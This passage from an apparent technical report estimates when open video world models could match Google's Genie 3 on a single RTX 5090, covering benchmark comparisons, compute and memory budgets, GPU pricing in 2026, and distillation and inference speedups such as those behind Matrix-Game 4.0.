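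| Disagreement about the sun's direction | 66° | 60° | 77° | 59° | 98° |
| Character consistency after a full turn, billiard scene | 30% | 88% | – | 16% | – |
| Character consistency after a full turn, mirror scene | 85% | 65% | – | 5% | – |
| Surroundings fit the description, racing scene | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

LingBot-World performs about as well as Project Genie here, better on some tests and worse on others. It also followed commands better. In a scene where the player rolls a ball, LingBot-World followed the command almost perfectly, while Project Genie moved the ball roughly away from the commanded direction. These results support a short lag between frontier and open releases for several abilities. They provide little evidence about home computers, since LingBot-World has 28 billion parameters and the smaller models generally did worse.

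An open model can match Google's Project Genie on physics partly because Project Genie is still not very good at it. In a scene where a rolling ball should knock over a row of dominoes, Project Genie generated the whole chain of events in 3 of 15 runs, while the judging software recognised the full chain in 13 of 15 runs of the real simulation. In billiards, errors in momentum and energy averaged 27% for Project Genie and 23% for Matrix-Game 2.0, an open model from August 2025.

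There are reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. Hu and colleagues made five runs per scene, and some results varied enormously between runs. They also did not run every test on every model. The starting pictures are simple Unity scenes of balls, chessboards and cars, so they reveal little about a model's ability to generate the rich worlds people associate with Genie 3. A model can score well on every test and still lose a blind vote on which world looks better.

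A second comparison, *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), includes a model that runs on a gaming card. It has over a thousand test cases, each with up to a minute of keyboard control. It checks whether the model responded correctly to each key, how much the picture degraded, whether walls stopped the player, and whether places looked the same on return. For the memory test, software rebuilds the scene in 3D from the outward journey and again from the return, then compares the two, so that a model isn't penalised for returning to a slightly different spot.

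ABot-World-0 reports its model's scores on this benchmark alongside Genie 3's. Its model scored higher on four of seven measures, including how exactly it followed key presses (0.53 against 0.47) and visual appeal (0.50 against 0.47). Genie 3 was slightly better on image sharpness and physical mechanics, and clearly better on memory (0.61 against 0.50). This is the most direct evidence that a model running on one RTX 5090 can approach Genie 3, and memory is the missing ability here, as it is in the table of lags.

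But the testers were not independent. Alibaba's AMAP CV Lab led the work on the benchmark, and the lab's GitHub account hosts ABot-World. Some scores in the developers' table also look odd. HY-World 1.5, the release that contains HY-WorldPlay, gets 0.14 for how its picture looks, less than a third of Genie 3's score. Xu and colleagues multiply a model's overall third-person score by the share of cases in which the character stays trackable. If the table applies a similar penalty to each measure, the 0.14 may be low because characters became untrackable, not because the picture looks bad. The comparison between ABot-World-0 and Genie 3 would then also mix quality with how reliably each model keeps the character trackable.

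Xu and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested does reliably well on everything. Memory deteriorates most sharply as runs get longer, and open models trail closed ones on mechanics. No published test yet has raters choose blindly between Genie 3 and a model running live on a gaming card, so the objection still applies to claims of a full match. The single-ability lags are best read as estimates of when a match became plausible.

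### Genie 4 and the new clocks

In October 2026, Genie 4 added sound and speech, which Genie 3 lacked, and set a new standard for how people move in a generated world. These advances gave forecasters new lags to measure, but by early December only a little over a month had passed. Any lag that starts with Genie 4 is therefore a censored observation, known only to exceed one month, and forecasters can infer almost nothing from it about how long the lag will last.

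Genie 4 is a poor starting point for measuring the lag in sound alone. *EchoWM* (August 2026) describes an open world model that generates environmental sound and speech along with video, in both general and game scenes. Most other world models remain mainly visual, according to the paper. If EchoWM can be played live with sound as good as Genie 4's, an open system had this ability before Google's did. However, the strictest question also requires speech that answers the player.

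Human motion has no such early match, and it is harder to measure. Xu and colleagues check whether a character keeps its face, build and clothes, and Qian and colleagues work on the same problem with four reference pictures. Neither method tests whether the person walks, turns or picks something up convincingly. Code-defined worlds may produce convincing human motion first, because a game engine can supply the body's movement and leave the video model to add skin and cloth. For pure world models, someone will first have to devise a movement test that can also be run on Genie 4.

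## What a consumer GPU can compute and hold

ABot-World-0, the pure world model that has come closest to Genie 3 on one RTX 5090, has 5 billion parameters. LingBot-World, which did about as well as Project Genie in outside tests, has 28 billion and runs on data-centre GPUs. A model's size, resolution and number of denoising steps are enough for a quick estimate of whether it could run on a gaming card. The operation counts and memory budgets below are this report's estimates from published dimensions and could easily be off by a quarter.

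### Counting the operations

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, so one pass over $N$ tokens with $P$ parameters takes about $2PN$ operations. For live play this becomes

$$\text{operations per second} \approx 2 \times P \times N \times n \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in a chunk, $n$ the number of passes per chunk and $r$ the number of chunks per second. Attention and decoding come on top. If a model uses only some of its parameters in each pass, $P$ counts only those in use. This is probably why *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* lists LingBot-World at 14 billion parameters, half its full size.

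Matrix-Game 4.0 is a good case to start with because Zhang and colleagues publish its dimensions. Its video model has 5 billion parameters. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, so a chunk at 864 by 480 has 27 × 15 = 405 tokens. The one-step version makes two passes per chunk, one to denoise it and one to write its entry in the KV cache. At 60 FPS it has to generate 15 chunks a second:

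$$2 \times (5 \times 10^9) \times 405 \times 2 \times 15 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}$$

or about 120 trillion operations per second.

At 720p, the same model would handle about 880 tokens per chunk. (720 isn't divisible by 32, which may be why ABot-World-0 and Matrix-Game 3.5 generate 704 lines.) At Genie 3's 24 FPS, it would need to generate only six chunks a second, which would take about 106 trillion operations per second, slightly fewer than 480p at 60 FPS.

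In a model with 14 billion active parameters and an encoder that compresses half as much in each direction, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 720p chunk has 3,600 tokens. Running it at 24 FPS with four denoising steps and a cache pass takes about 3,000 trillion operations per second, nearly 29 times as many as the smaller model needs. The larger parameter count accounts for only a factor of 2.8, while the extra passes account for 2.5 and the weaker compression for 4.1.

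### What the card delivers in practice

NVIDIA's advertised speed for the RTX 5090, 3,352 trillion operations per second, assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity, which skips half the multiplications in a network whose developers have set half the weights to zero in the required pattern. That speed would seem to be enough even for the 14-billion-parameter model, but NVIDIA gives lower peaks for ordinary networks. With results added up at high precision, they are 1,676 trillion at 4 bits, 419 trillion at 8 bits and 209.5 trillion at 16 bits, which is a sixteenth of the advertised figure.

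No program reaches the peak. By the formula above, the one-step Matrix-Game 4.0 performs about 169 trillion operations per second at its measured 83 FPS, or 40% of the 8-bit peak. The two-step version makes three passes per chunk at 57 FPS, which comes to 173 trillion. The two results are close, which suggests that the formula includes most of the work that takes time.

Smaller cards come closer to their peaks, with the RTX 5080 reaching about 60% and the RTX 5070 Ti about 67% on the figures from Zhang and colleagues, though with a fixed caption. Short chunks give the GPU little work per pass, so a larger chip is harder to keep busy. Before the developers optimised their code, the system ran at 4.5 FPS with four steps, about 11% of the 16-bit peak. A model may therefore run several times slower at release than a few months later.

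On this evidence, 170 trillion operations per second is a reasonable working figure for well-written 8-bit code on an RTX 5090.

| Case | Passes per chunk | Needed, trillions per second | Share of 8-bit peak | Share of working figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, 480p, 60 FPS | 2 | 122 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 billion parameters, 720p, 24 FPS | 2 | 106 | 25% | 62% |
| 5 billion parameters, 720p, 24 FPS | 5 | 264 | 63% | 155% |
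| 14 billion parameters, 720p, 24 FPS | 5 | 3,024 | 7 times | 18 times |

The third row is consistent with ABot-World-0's performance. If it makes five passes per chunk and its tokens are the same size as Matrix-Game 4.0's, its 8-bit version also performs about 168 trillion operations per second while the network is running, and it reaches 13.3 FPS rather than 24. Decoding adds little time, since the light decoder takes 72 milliseconds per chunk and the network takes 787.

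Using 4-bit numbers raises the theoretical peak speed fourfold, but the real gain has been much smaller. In ABot-World-0, going from 8 bits to 4 cut the network's time per chunk from 787 to 639 milliseconds, or 19%. The developers converted only the network's large matrix multiplications, so the rest of the work took as long as before. NVIDIA (2025) claimed in a conference presentation that 4-bit numbers more than doubled the speed of the image generator FLUX.1 dev on an RTX 5090. Doubling a world model's speed this way would still leave the 14-billion-parameter case nine times too slow.

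Memory bandwidth matters less for world models than for language models, because a language model answering one user reads all its weights for each token, while a world model processes hundreds of tokens per read. At 8 bits, Matrix-Game 4.0 has 5 GB of weights and reads them 30 times a second to run at 60 FPS. This takes 150 GB per second of bandwidth, and an RTX 5090 has 1,792 GB per second.

### What has to fit in memory

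Epoch AI estimates the memory a language model needs by adding up its weights, its KV cache and about 2 GiB for running the software (1 GiB is 1.07 GB). The same sum works for a world model if it also includes the decoder and the text encoder, which turns written prompts into numbers.

A model's weights take two bytes of memory per parameter at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and, by Epoch AI's average, 0.54 at 4 bits. All the parameters take up memory, including those a given forward pass doesn't use.

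| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 10 GB | 5 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7.6 GB |
| 28 billion | 56 GB | 28 GB | 15 GB |
| 33 billion (MiniMax H3) | 66 GB | 33 GB | 18 GB |

Measurements of ABot-World-0 closely match the first row. Going from 16 bits to 8 should save 5 GB (4.7 GiB), and measured peak memory fell by 4.6 GiB, from 20.5 to 15.9 GiB. A faster way of encoding positions then added 3.4 GiB, which shows that developers sometimes use spare memory to gain speed.

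The text encoder can be as large as the video model. Matrix-Game 4.0 peaks at 18.2 GiB on the RTX 5090 with the encoder on the card. With a fixed caption it needs 12.8 GiB on the RTX 5080 and 10.9 GiB on the RTX 5070 Ti, probably in large part because the encoder can be unloaded once it has processed the caption. A local model that matches Genie 3 could keep its encoder in the computer's main memory and load it onto the card when the player types, since the question about Genie 3 allows ten seconds for an edit to appear. Matching Genie 4 is harder, because the sound generator and whatever writes the characters' replies would also need memory on the card.

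### The cost of remembering

The KV cache is the only part that grows with the length of time the model remembers. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value as wide as the network itself. Matrix-Game 4.0's network is 3,072 numbers wide and has 30 layers (blocks), so the cache needs

$$2 \times 3{,}072 \times 30 = 184{,}320$$

numbers per token, or 369 kilobytes at 16 bits. A model with these dimensions generating 720p at 24 FPS produces 5,280 tokens a second, so each second of history takes up 1.9 GB. Epoch AI's estimate for language models allows for a context of 8,000 tokens, which such a world model would use up in a second and a half.

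A full minute of history would take 117 GB at 16 bits, 58 GB at 8 bits and 29 GB at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version would leave no room for the model on an RTX 5090.

History also takes computing time, because every new token has to be compared with every stored one. One pass adds roughly

$$4 \times N \times M \times w \times b$$

operations, where $M$ is the number of tokens the model can look back on, $w$ the width of the network and $b$ the number of layers. In Matrix-Game 4.0, which keeps the latest 20 chunks, this adds nearly a third to the work of each pass. Including it, the card's measured rate is about 220 trillion operations per second rather than 170. At 720p and 24 FPS, with two passes per chunk, every second of history adds about 21 trillion.

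The 5-billion-parameter model needs 106 trillion operations per second before it processes any history, which leaves about 114 trillion, enough for five or six seconds of history. If the weights take 5 GB, the text encoder 7 GB, and the decoder and working space 4 GB, the remaining 16 GB of memory would hold about eight seconds at 16 bits or sixteen at 8 bits. Speed is therefore the tighter limit in both cases, though only slightly at 16 bits.

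The larger model is limited by speed too. Its 14 billion active parameters would fit in the GPU's memory at 8 bits, but it would run at about an eighteenth of the required speed. There would also be room for almost no history. If the model is 5,120 numbers wide with 40 layers, which is typical for its size, each second of 720p history takes 18 GB at 16 bits.

Genie 3's memory of places lasts up to a minute. A home model that kept the whole minute in its cache would need over 1,200 trillion operations per second for attention alone, about three times the RTX 5090's 8-bit peak. It has to select which earlier views to use, as ReWorld does by retrieving six of them. Six views at 720p use about the same resources as one second of continuous history. With three seconds of recent frames and six retrieved views, the 5-billion-parameter model would need about 190 trillion operations per second and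 24 GB of memory, both within the RTX 5090's limits.

So the card is probably fast enough to match Genie 3's resolution, frame rate and memory together, but only with one denoising step per chunk. Nobody has shown that a pure world model of this size can match Genie 3's quality in a single step. The next section covers how developers train models to need fewer steps.

### How fast gaming cards improve

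NVIDIA has launched only two new generations of gaming cards since the RTX 3090 came out in 2020. The speeds in the table are peaks without sparsity, and the prices are launch list prices.

| | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | September 2020 | October 2022 | January 2025 |
| 16-bit speed, trillions per second | 71 | 165 | 210 |
| 8-bit floating-point speed | not supported | 330 | 419 |
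| 4-bit floating-point speed | not supported | not supported | 1,676 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 936 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
| Power | 350 W | 450 W | 575 W |
| List price | $1,499 | $1,599 | $1,999 |

From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, 16-bit speed grew by about 28% a year and memory by only 7%. Most of the speed gain came with the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* found the RTX 5090 just 27% faster than the RTX 4090 at 8 bits, after more than two years. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* (2025) judged that few people would have objected if NVIDIA had sold the card as an RTX 4090 Ti. NVIDIA made both chips with the same manufacturing process, and the newer one is 23% larger and uses 28% more power.

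Price-performance followed a similar pattern, improving by about 20% a year over the whole period but by almost nothing in the latest generation. At list price, a dollar bought 47 billion 16-bit operations per second with the RTX 3090, 103 billion with the RTX 4090 and 105 billion with the RTX 5090.

New number formats let GPUs compute at lower precision. When each card is measured at its lowest floating-point precision, peak speed roughly doubled every year. Developers benefit from these formats, but the benefit can fall far short of the gain in peak speed, as with ABot-World-0's 19% saving. The trend also can't continue for long, since there is little room below 4 bits.

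### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 the reference card, the RTX 5090, rose far above its list price. In August 2025 Epoch AI described it as costing under $2,500. Tom's Hardware later reported a higher price in *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. By October 2026 the card cost $9,400 in the US, according to price data reported in TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). At that price a dollar buys about 22 billion 16-bit operations per second, less than half of what it bought with an RTX 3090 in 2020.

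TechRadar attributes the rise mainly to a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres are buying in huge quantities. Prices of cheaper cards have risen too. The original price survey, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. The RTX 5080 reached $2,200 in the US, 120% above list price, but was only 40% above list price in the UK. In early November, *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) reported that further increases of up to $500 were expected.

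The shortage appears to have delayed new cards too, although the evidence comes from leaks and unnamed sources, not NVIDIA. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028* relays a report by The Information that NVIDIA had finished designing an improved RTX 50 series, the Super cards, but postponed it in December 2025 without a new date. One obstacle is that these cards need 3 GB memory chips, which cost three times as much as 2 GB chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready*. Rumours had put the release of a 24 GB RTX 5080 Super in January 2027, but TechRadar reports that the companies that would build it had not received the design.

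The RTX 5090 may be disappearing from shops. TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* reports a leaker's claim that NVIDIA will use all further chips of this type in professional cards. TechRadar finds the claim believable but treats it with caution. It also reports a rumour that the successor will arrive in 2028. If that is right, the RTX 5090 will have been the top gaming card for at least three years.

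High prices limit how many people can afford an RTX 5090, but they don't change the date on which a model first runs on one, because a tester needs only one card. They may also lead developers to aim at cheaper cards. An RTX 5080 has 54% of the RTX 5090's computing power and cost less than a quarter as much in October, but it has only 16 GB of memory. Memory is a serious limit on cards like that, and it is the first limit models reach on the 8 GB cards that many players own. Matrix-Game 4.0 needs 10.9 GiB even at its lowest-memory published setting.

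### How much of the lag new cards remove

New cards and better methods both bring a capability closer to home computers. Let $h$ be the factor by which the top card's speed grows in a year, and $m$ the factor by which better methods reduce the computation that a given world needs. A year of card improvements then does as much as

$$12 \times \frac{\ln h}{\ln m}$$

months of better methods. There is no good measurement of $m$ for world models, so the table tries two values.

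| Growth in card speed | Methods halve the computation each year | Methods quarter it each year |
|---|---|---|
| 28% a year, as from 2020 to 2025 | 4.3 months | 2.2 months |
| 11% a year, as from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| No new card | none | none |

Hardware alone has therefore removed perhaps two to four months of lag per year since 2020, and only one or two at the latest generation's pace. It won't remove any more until a faster card goes on sale, which may not happen before 2028. The questions about Genie 3 and Genie 4 specify the RTX 5090, so later cards can't bring their dates forward. A forecast for the best gaming card of the day should allow for a jump when the next generation arrives, rather than a steady gain each year.

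## How distillation and faster inference bring models onto one GPU

An RTX 5090 has enough computing power to run a 5-billion-parameter world model at 720p and 24 FPS, with some memory of places, if the model makes only two passes through its network per chunk of video. An ordinary video generator makes far more. The open generator Wan2.1 takes 50 denoising steps and normally runs its network twice at each step, once with the text prompt and once without, so that the result follows the prompt more closely. It therefore makes 100 passes to produce a clip, which users can't steer.

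Developers close most of this gap by distillation, in which a slow model (the teacher) guides the training of a fast one (the student). *minWM* reports timings for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 on one A800, a data-centre GPU. The original model took 269 seconds to produce its first frame, not counting encoding and decoding. A causal version, which generates chunk by chunk, took 28.7 seconds, and a causal version with four denoising steps took 1.1 seconds. Working in chunks therefore cut the wait by a factor of about 9, and using fewer steps cut it by a further factor of about 25, roughly what one would expect from replacing 100 passes with four.

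The current method grew out of two earlier ones, CausVid (2025) and Self Forcing (June 2025). CausVid trained a causal student to reproduce the frames of a full-clip teacher, then to match the statistical distribution of the teacher's videos. Self Forcing improved the matching step. Researchers later corrected the frame-reproduction step and settled on three stages.

### Teacher forcing makes the model causal

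Developers first train the full-clip model to generate each chunk from the chunks before it. The training videos are real, so the earlier chunks are clean footage. The current chunk is mixed with noise as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network predicts the difference between the noise and the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t^i, t \mid x_0^{<i}) - (\epsilon - x_0^i) \big\|^2$$

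Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction for chunk $i$, and $x_0^{<i}$ is the real chunks before it. The network receives a clean and a noisy copy of the video side by side. A mask lets each noisy chunk attend only to itself and the clean chunks before it, so one pass trains the network on every chunk.

This removes the dependence on future frames, but the model still needs dozens of steps. It has also been trained only on real footage, so its own errors still build up during play. The DOOM model's developers countered this by adding noise to past frames, but Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal-rCM* that artificial noise doesn't resemble those errors.

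### Consistency distillation cuts the number of steps

From a given starting noise, the causal teacher follows a fixed path to a finished chunk, in many small steps. A student that could jump from any point on that path straight to the end would need only one step. Consistency distillation trains the student to do this by requiring neighbouring points on the path to lead to the same result:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[ w(t)\, d\big( G_\theta(x_t^i, t \mid x_0^{<i}),\; G_{\theta^-}(\hat{x}_{t-\Delta t}^i, t-\Delta t \mid x_0^{<i}) \big) \Big]$$

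$G_\theta$ is the student's prediction of the finished chunk, and $G_{\theta^-}$ is the same prediction from a slowly updated copy of the student. The teacher takes one small step from $x_t^i$ to reach $\hat{x}_{t-\Delta t}^i$. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two predictions, and $w$ weights each noise level. At $t = 0$ the chunk is already finished, so the student must return it unchanged. Training gradually extends correct predictions from this known endpoint back towards pure noise.

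CausVid and Self Forcing used a simpler method, ODE distillation. They ran the full-clip teacher to the end and trained the student to jump directly to its finished frames. In Causal Forcing, Zhu and colleagues showed why this produces blur. The teacher shapes each frame partly according to later ones. If a car reaches a junction and turns left in one video and right in another, the same noisy frame can lead to two different clean frames. Because the student cannot see the later frames, it minimises its error by averaging the two, which smears the car across both lanes.

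Causal Forcing avoids this by using a causal teacher, which doesn't have access to later frames either. Compared with Self Forcing at the same speed, it scored 19.3% higher on amount of motion, 16.7% higher on following instructions and 8.7% higher on VisionReward, a model trained to predict which videos people prefer.

It took a lot of compute, though, because the teacher had to run all of its steps (48, for example) for every training video. For 80,000 videos, this stage took about 11,600 GPU-hours on A800s and 1,900 GiB of storage. In Causal Forcing++, Zhu and colleagues switched to the consistency method above, which needed about 2,900 GPU-hours and no extra storage. Zheng and colleagues shrank the gap $\Delta t$ to zero and used an exact derivative instead. They had to write their own attention code, but in their tests 1,000 to 2,000 training iterations gave a better few-step model than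 10,000 iterations with a finite gap.

The student is now fast, but it can at best match the causal teacher, which is weaker than the full-clip model. It also still has not been trained to continue its own frames.

### Distribution matching on the student's own video

In the last stage, the student generates a whole video from its own earlier chunks, just as it will during play. Training then makes its videos, taken as a group, more like those of the full-clip teacher. This requires two further networks. One is the full-clip teacher itself, which stays fixed. The other trains continually on the student's latest videos. Given a noisy version of a student video, each network estimates a score, which is the direction of change that would make the video more probable. The student is updated with the difference between the scores:

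$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_3 = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[ \big( s_{\text{real}}(\tilde{x}_t, t) - s_{\text{fake}}(\tilde{x}_t, t) \big) \frac{\partial \tilde{x}}{\partial \theta} \Big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the student's video and $\tilde{x}_t$ is its noisy version. The score $s_{\text{real}}$ points towards videos the teacher is likely to make, and $s_{\text{fake}}$ points towards videos the student already makes. Once the student's videos have the same distribution as the teacher's, the scores cancel and the student stops changing.

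A full-clip teacher causes no blur here because it evaluates the finished video rather than specifying each frame. It can also be much larger than the student. Both Causal Forcing++ and Causal-rCM used a 14-billion-parameter teacher for a 1.3-billion-parameter student.

CausVid already had a stage like this, but its student generated each frame from real footage, so the frames together didn't form a video the student would generate by itself. Self Forcing's main contribution was to run the student on its own output, so that training could correct the errors that arise in use.

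The order of the stages matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the consistency stage with distribution matching, using a causal teacher, the first few frames were sharper, but later ones drifted quickly, with severe camera shifts. They suggest that distribution matching concentrates the student on a few very likely continuations, so if a flaw in earlier frames makes one of these go wrong, most of the student's videos go wrong too. A consistency-trained student keeps a wider spread of continuations, some of which are still good. This explanation is intuitive and unproven, but it fits what they observed.

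Distribution matching favours typical videos over varied ones, and it corrects errors only over the length of the training videos, which was 81 frames in most of these experiments. ABot-World-0's developers addressed the length limit with a method they call LongForcing, which trains the model on long outputs with a longer-range teacher. The 60-second test in *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* compared two versions that had both trained on their own output and differed only in how much video the teacher covered. The comparison is fairly direct evidence that a longer-range teacher reduces drift, but the size of the reduction is hard to judge because the developers published curves without numerical values.

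Matrix-Game 4.0 gets a similar benefit from an ordinary teacher. According to Zhang and colleagues, its student generates up to 121 latent frames (each of which decodes to four video frames), or about 20 seconds of video. The score networks evaluate only the last 21 latent frames, so errors have time to build up before the teacher corrects them. But a teacher that covers only the last few seconds can't penalise the student when a street looks different from how it did 15 seconds earlier. Matrix-Game 4.0 has less need for that check because its game engine keeps the layout.

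### One step, two steps or four

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on the small Wan2.1 model at 832 by 480, using one A800 and excluding decoding time. CausVid, Self Forcing and Causal Forcing generate three latent frames per chunk, while Causal Forcing++ generates one.

| Method | Steps | FPS | First frame | VBench | Motion | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausVid | 4 | 10.4 | 0.60 s | 81.3 | 62 | 5.7 |
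| Self Forcing | 4 | 10.4 | 0.60 s | 83.7 | 57 | 5.8 |
| Causal Forcing | 4 | 10.4 | 0.60 s | 84.0 | 68 | 6.3 |
| Causal Forcing++ | 4 | 8.7 | 0.27 s | 84.1 | 71 | 6.8 |
| Causal Forcing++ | 2 | 14.1 | 0.27 s | 84.1 | 64 | 6.7 |
| Causal Forcing++ | 1 | 20.7 | 0.27 s | 83.4 | 66 | 5.4 |

Going from four steps to one made Causal Forcing++ only 2.4 times as fast because the cache pass remains, so the total falls from five passes to two. The wait for the first frame doesn't change because all three versions use four steps for the first latent frame, which sets up the scene.

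In this comparison, using two steps reduced quality only slightly, but using one step lowered the VisionReward score by a fifth. The score for following instructions fell from 51 with two steps to 38 with one.

With one latent frame per chunk, Zheng and colleagues' student model scored 84.6 on VBench with either one or two steps, and 84.3 with four, partly because the four-step version was harder to train. Its camera began to drift steadily to one side, and training stayed stable for only about 1,000 iterations, compared with 3,000 for the others. With three latent frames per chunk, four steps did slightly better, because motion has to be consistent across a longer chunk and the extra steps help with that.

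But Zheng and colleagues' main results use only VBench, which is a poor measure of the quality lost by generating video in one step. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, going from four steps to one lowered the VBench score by less than 1% but the VisionReward score by 20%. Zheng and colleagues' small student also scored higher on VBench than the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, which got 83.4 with its full 100 passes. A student trained to imitate a model is unlikely to be better than it in general. More likely, distribution matching favours the kind of typical, clean video that scores well on VBench. Skipping the consistency stage gave their highest VBench score, 85.0, but made water, hair and leaves too smooth and too saturated. They recommended keeping the stage despite the lower score.

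All of these tests used text prompts and short clips. Zhu and colleagues built a version that follows camera movements, but it uses four steps and longer chunks, and they left a faster one for future work. Zheng and colleagues adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 model to steerable driving scenes and showed example pictures without scores. Steering might make one-step generation easier, since the player's action determines where the camera goes. Zheng and colleagues expect it to eliminate the sideways drift. Steering could also make one-step generation harder, because players do things that rarely happen in training videos. Nobody has yet published a test that shows which effect is larger in a general world model.

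Zheng and colleagues got down to two passes another way, by skipping the separate cache pass and storing the entries from the last denoising step, even though that chunk still contained some noise. With three latent frames per chunk, a two-step student trained this way scored 84.2, against 84.3 with the extra pass. With one latent frame per chunk, the score fell from 84.6 to 83.1. A developer can therefore use two passes for either one denoising step with a clean cache or two steps with a noisy one. The second option looked slightly better for longer chunks.

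### What distillation does to motion and variety

Distribution matching tends to reduce variety and motion, because a student model can score well by generating only the kinds of video its teacher makes most often. The resulting clips have oversaturated colours and smooth surfaces. In a game, streets could look alike or opponents could keep making the same move, though these experiments didn't test that.

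*Mask Forcing* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. During training, the method gives a random fifth of the positions in each half-finished chunk less noise than the rest. This makes the student's videos more varied, so the teacher can correct a wider range of them. In blind comparisons by 24 people, the modified versions of three existing methods won 79% to 83% of the votes on short videos. The change affects only training, so the model runs at the same speed.

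Better picture quality still came with less motion. When Zhao and colleagues gave less noise to half the positions instead of a fifth, the visual quality score rose from 9.8 to 10.2, but the motion score fell from 82 to 44. They also note that unwanted drift can inflate the motion score, because it measures movement of any kind.

Motion scores from different groups are also hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues trained their own version of Causal Forcing with one latent frame per chunk, which scored 28 for motion. Zhu and colleagues had reported 75 for nearly the same setup on the same prompts. A difference of a few points between two methods therefore means little unless the same group tested both.

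### How Matrix-Game 4.0 became 19 times faster

Even a distilled model can be far too slow if its code is inefficient. Zhang and colleagues published an unusually clear record of how they sped up Matrix-Game 4.0 on one RTX 5090. Each row of the table includes all the changes in the rows above it.

| Change added | FPS | Delay | Gain in FPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: causal model, 4 steps, full decoder | 4.5 | 1,110 ms | |
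| Small decoder | 6.5 | 867 ms | 1.4× |
| Faster position encoding, stored text data | 15.4 | 551 ms | 2.4× |
| 8-bit weights and CUDA Graph | 24.2 | 466 ms | 1.6× |
| Distillation to 1 step | 51.2 | 376 ms | 2.1× |
| Input and output in parallel with generation | 57.7 | 367 ms | 1.1× |
| Fused kernels | 65.8 | 121 ms | 1.1× |
| Ring cache | 73.7 | 117 ms | 1.1× |
| Attention split into parallel parts | 83.4 | 112 ms | 1.1× |

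The small decoder does the same job as the full decoder with much less computation. The biggest gain came from rewriting the code that marks each token's position in the video and storing the caption's keys and values until the caption changes.

Several of the other changes reduce the time the GPU spends waiting. A GPU runs many small programs, called kernels, and the CPU normally has to start each one. In a one-step model with short chunks, each kernel does so little work that starting it can take a large share of the time. A CUDA Graph records the whole sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command. Fused kernels combine several small operations into one program. In a ring cache, the newest frame overwrites the oldest, so the GPU doesn't have to shift the rest of the history.

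Distillation to one step contributed a factor of 2.1, and the other changes together contributed 8.8. This split understates distillation's effect, because the starting model had already been distilled to four steps. If an undistilled version needed 100 passes per chunk, as Wan2.1 does, distillation had removed 95 of them before the first row of the table, and in total it reduced the number of passes by a factor of about 50.

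The speedup credited to each row also depends on the order of the changes. A chunk initially took 889 milliseconds, and the small decoder cut about 274 milliseconds from that. Distilling the model to one step then gave a speedup of about 2.1 times, but it would have given only about 1.7 times if the developers had done it before replacing the slow decoder.

The fused kernels cut the delay most sharply, from 367 to 121 milliseconds, although they raised the frame rate by only 14%. The developers don't explain this, but a queue is a likely reason. The game engine ran at 60 FPS, and the fused kernels were the first change to take the video model above that rate. Below 60 FPS, the engine produces sketches faster than the model can render them, so each new one has to wait. The delay fell from more than five chunk times to about two. A small speed-up can therefore matter a lot if it takes a model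 past the rate the player or the engine needs.

### What low precision may cost

Matrix-Game 4.0 and ABot-World-0 both use 8-bit numbers and small decoders. Neither team has published a quality comparison with 16-bit numbers or measured how the small decoders affect fine detail. Zhang and colleagues did prepare their student model for the imperfections of the small encoder used in play, by passing the game engine's sketches through it on 80% of the steps in the last training stage.

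The 6-bit and 4-bit versions of ABot-World-0 are harder to judge because *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* gives their speed and memory use but no quality scores. Its developers call the 8-bit version their default when quality matters, which suggests that the others look worse. They keep the decoder and text encoder at higher precision because those parts are more sensitive to rounding, and they leave training the model to cope with low precision for later. The 4-bit version runs at 15.8 FPS on the card, compared with 13.3 for the 8-bit version, but without quality tests we can't tell whether it looks as good.

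They also discuss compressing the KV cache, again without measurements. Rounding errors in the cache may do more harm than elsewhere, because every later chunk uses the cached data until it is removed.

### Whether such gains can repeat

Between Self Forcing in June 2025 and Causal-rCM in 2026, the number of passes per chunk fell from five to two with no loss on VBench. This cut the network's work by a factor of 2.5, within the range of two to four times a year used earlier to compare better methods with new cards. Passes can't keep falling at that rate because a model needs at least one. Going from two to one would at most double the speed, and it would be difficult because a one-step model starts from pure noise. If it stored the data from that step instead of making a separate cache pass, later chunks would probably have a very poor record of what came before.

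Models that have not yet reached two passes have more to gain. If ABot-World-0 makes four denoising passes and one cache pass, each takes about 157 milliseconds in its faster 8-bit setting, and decoding takes 72. With two passes, a chunk of 12 frames would take

$$2 \times 157 + 72 = 386 \text{ ms}$$

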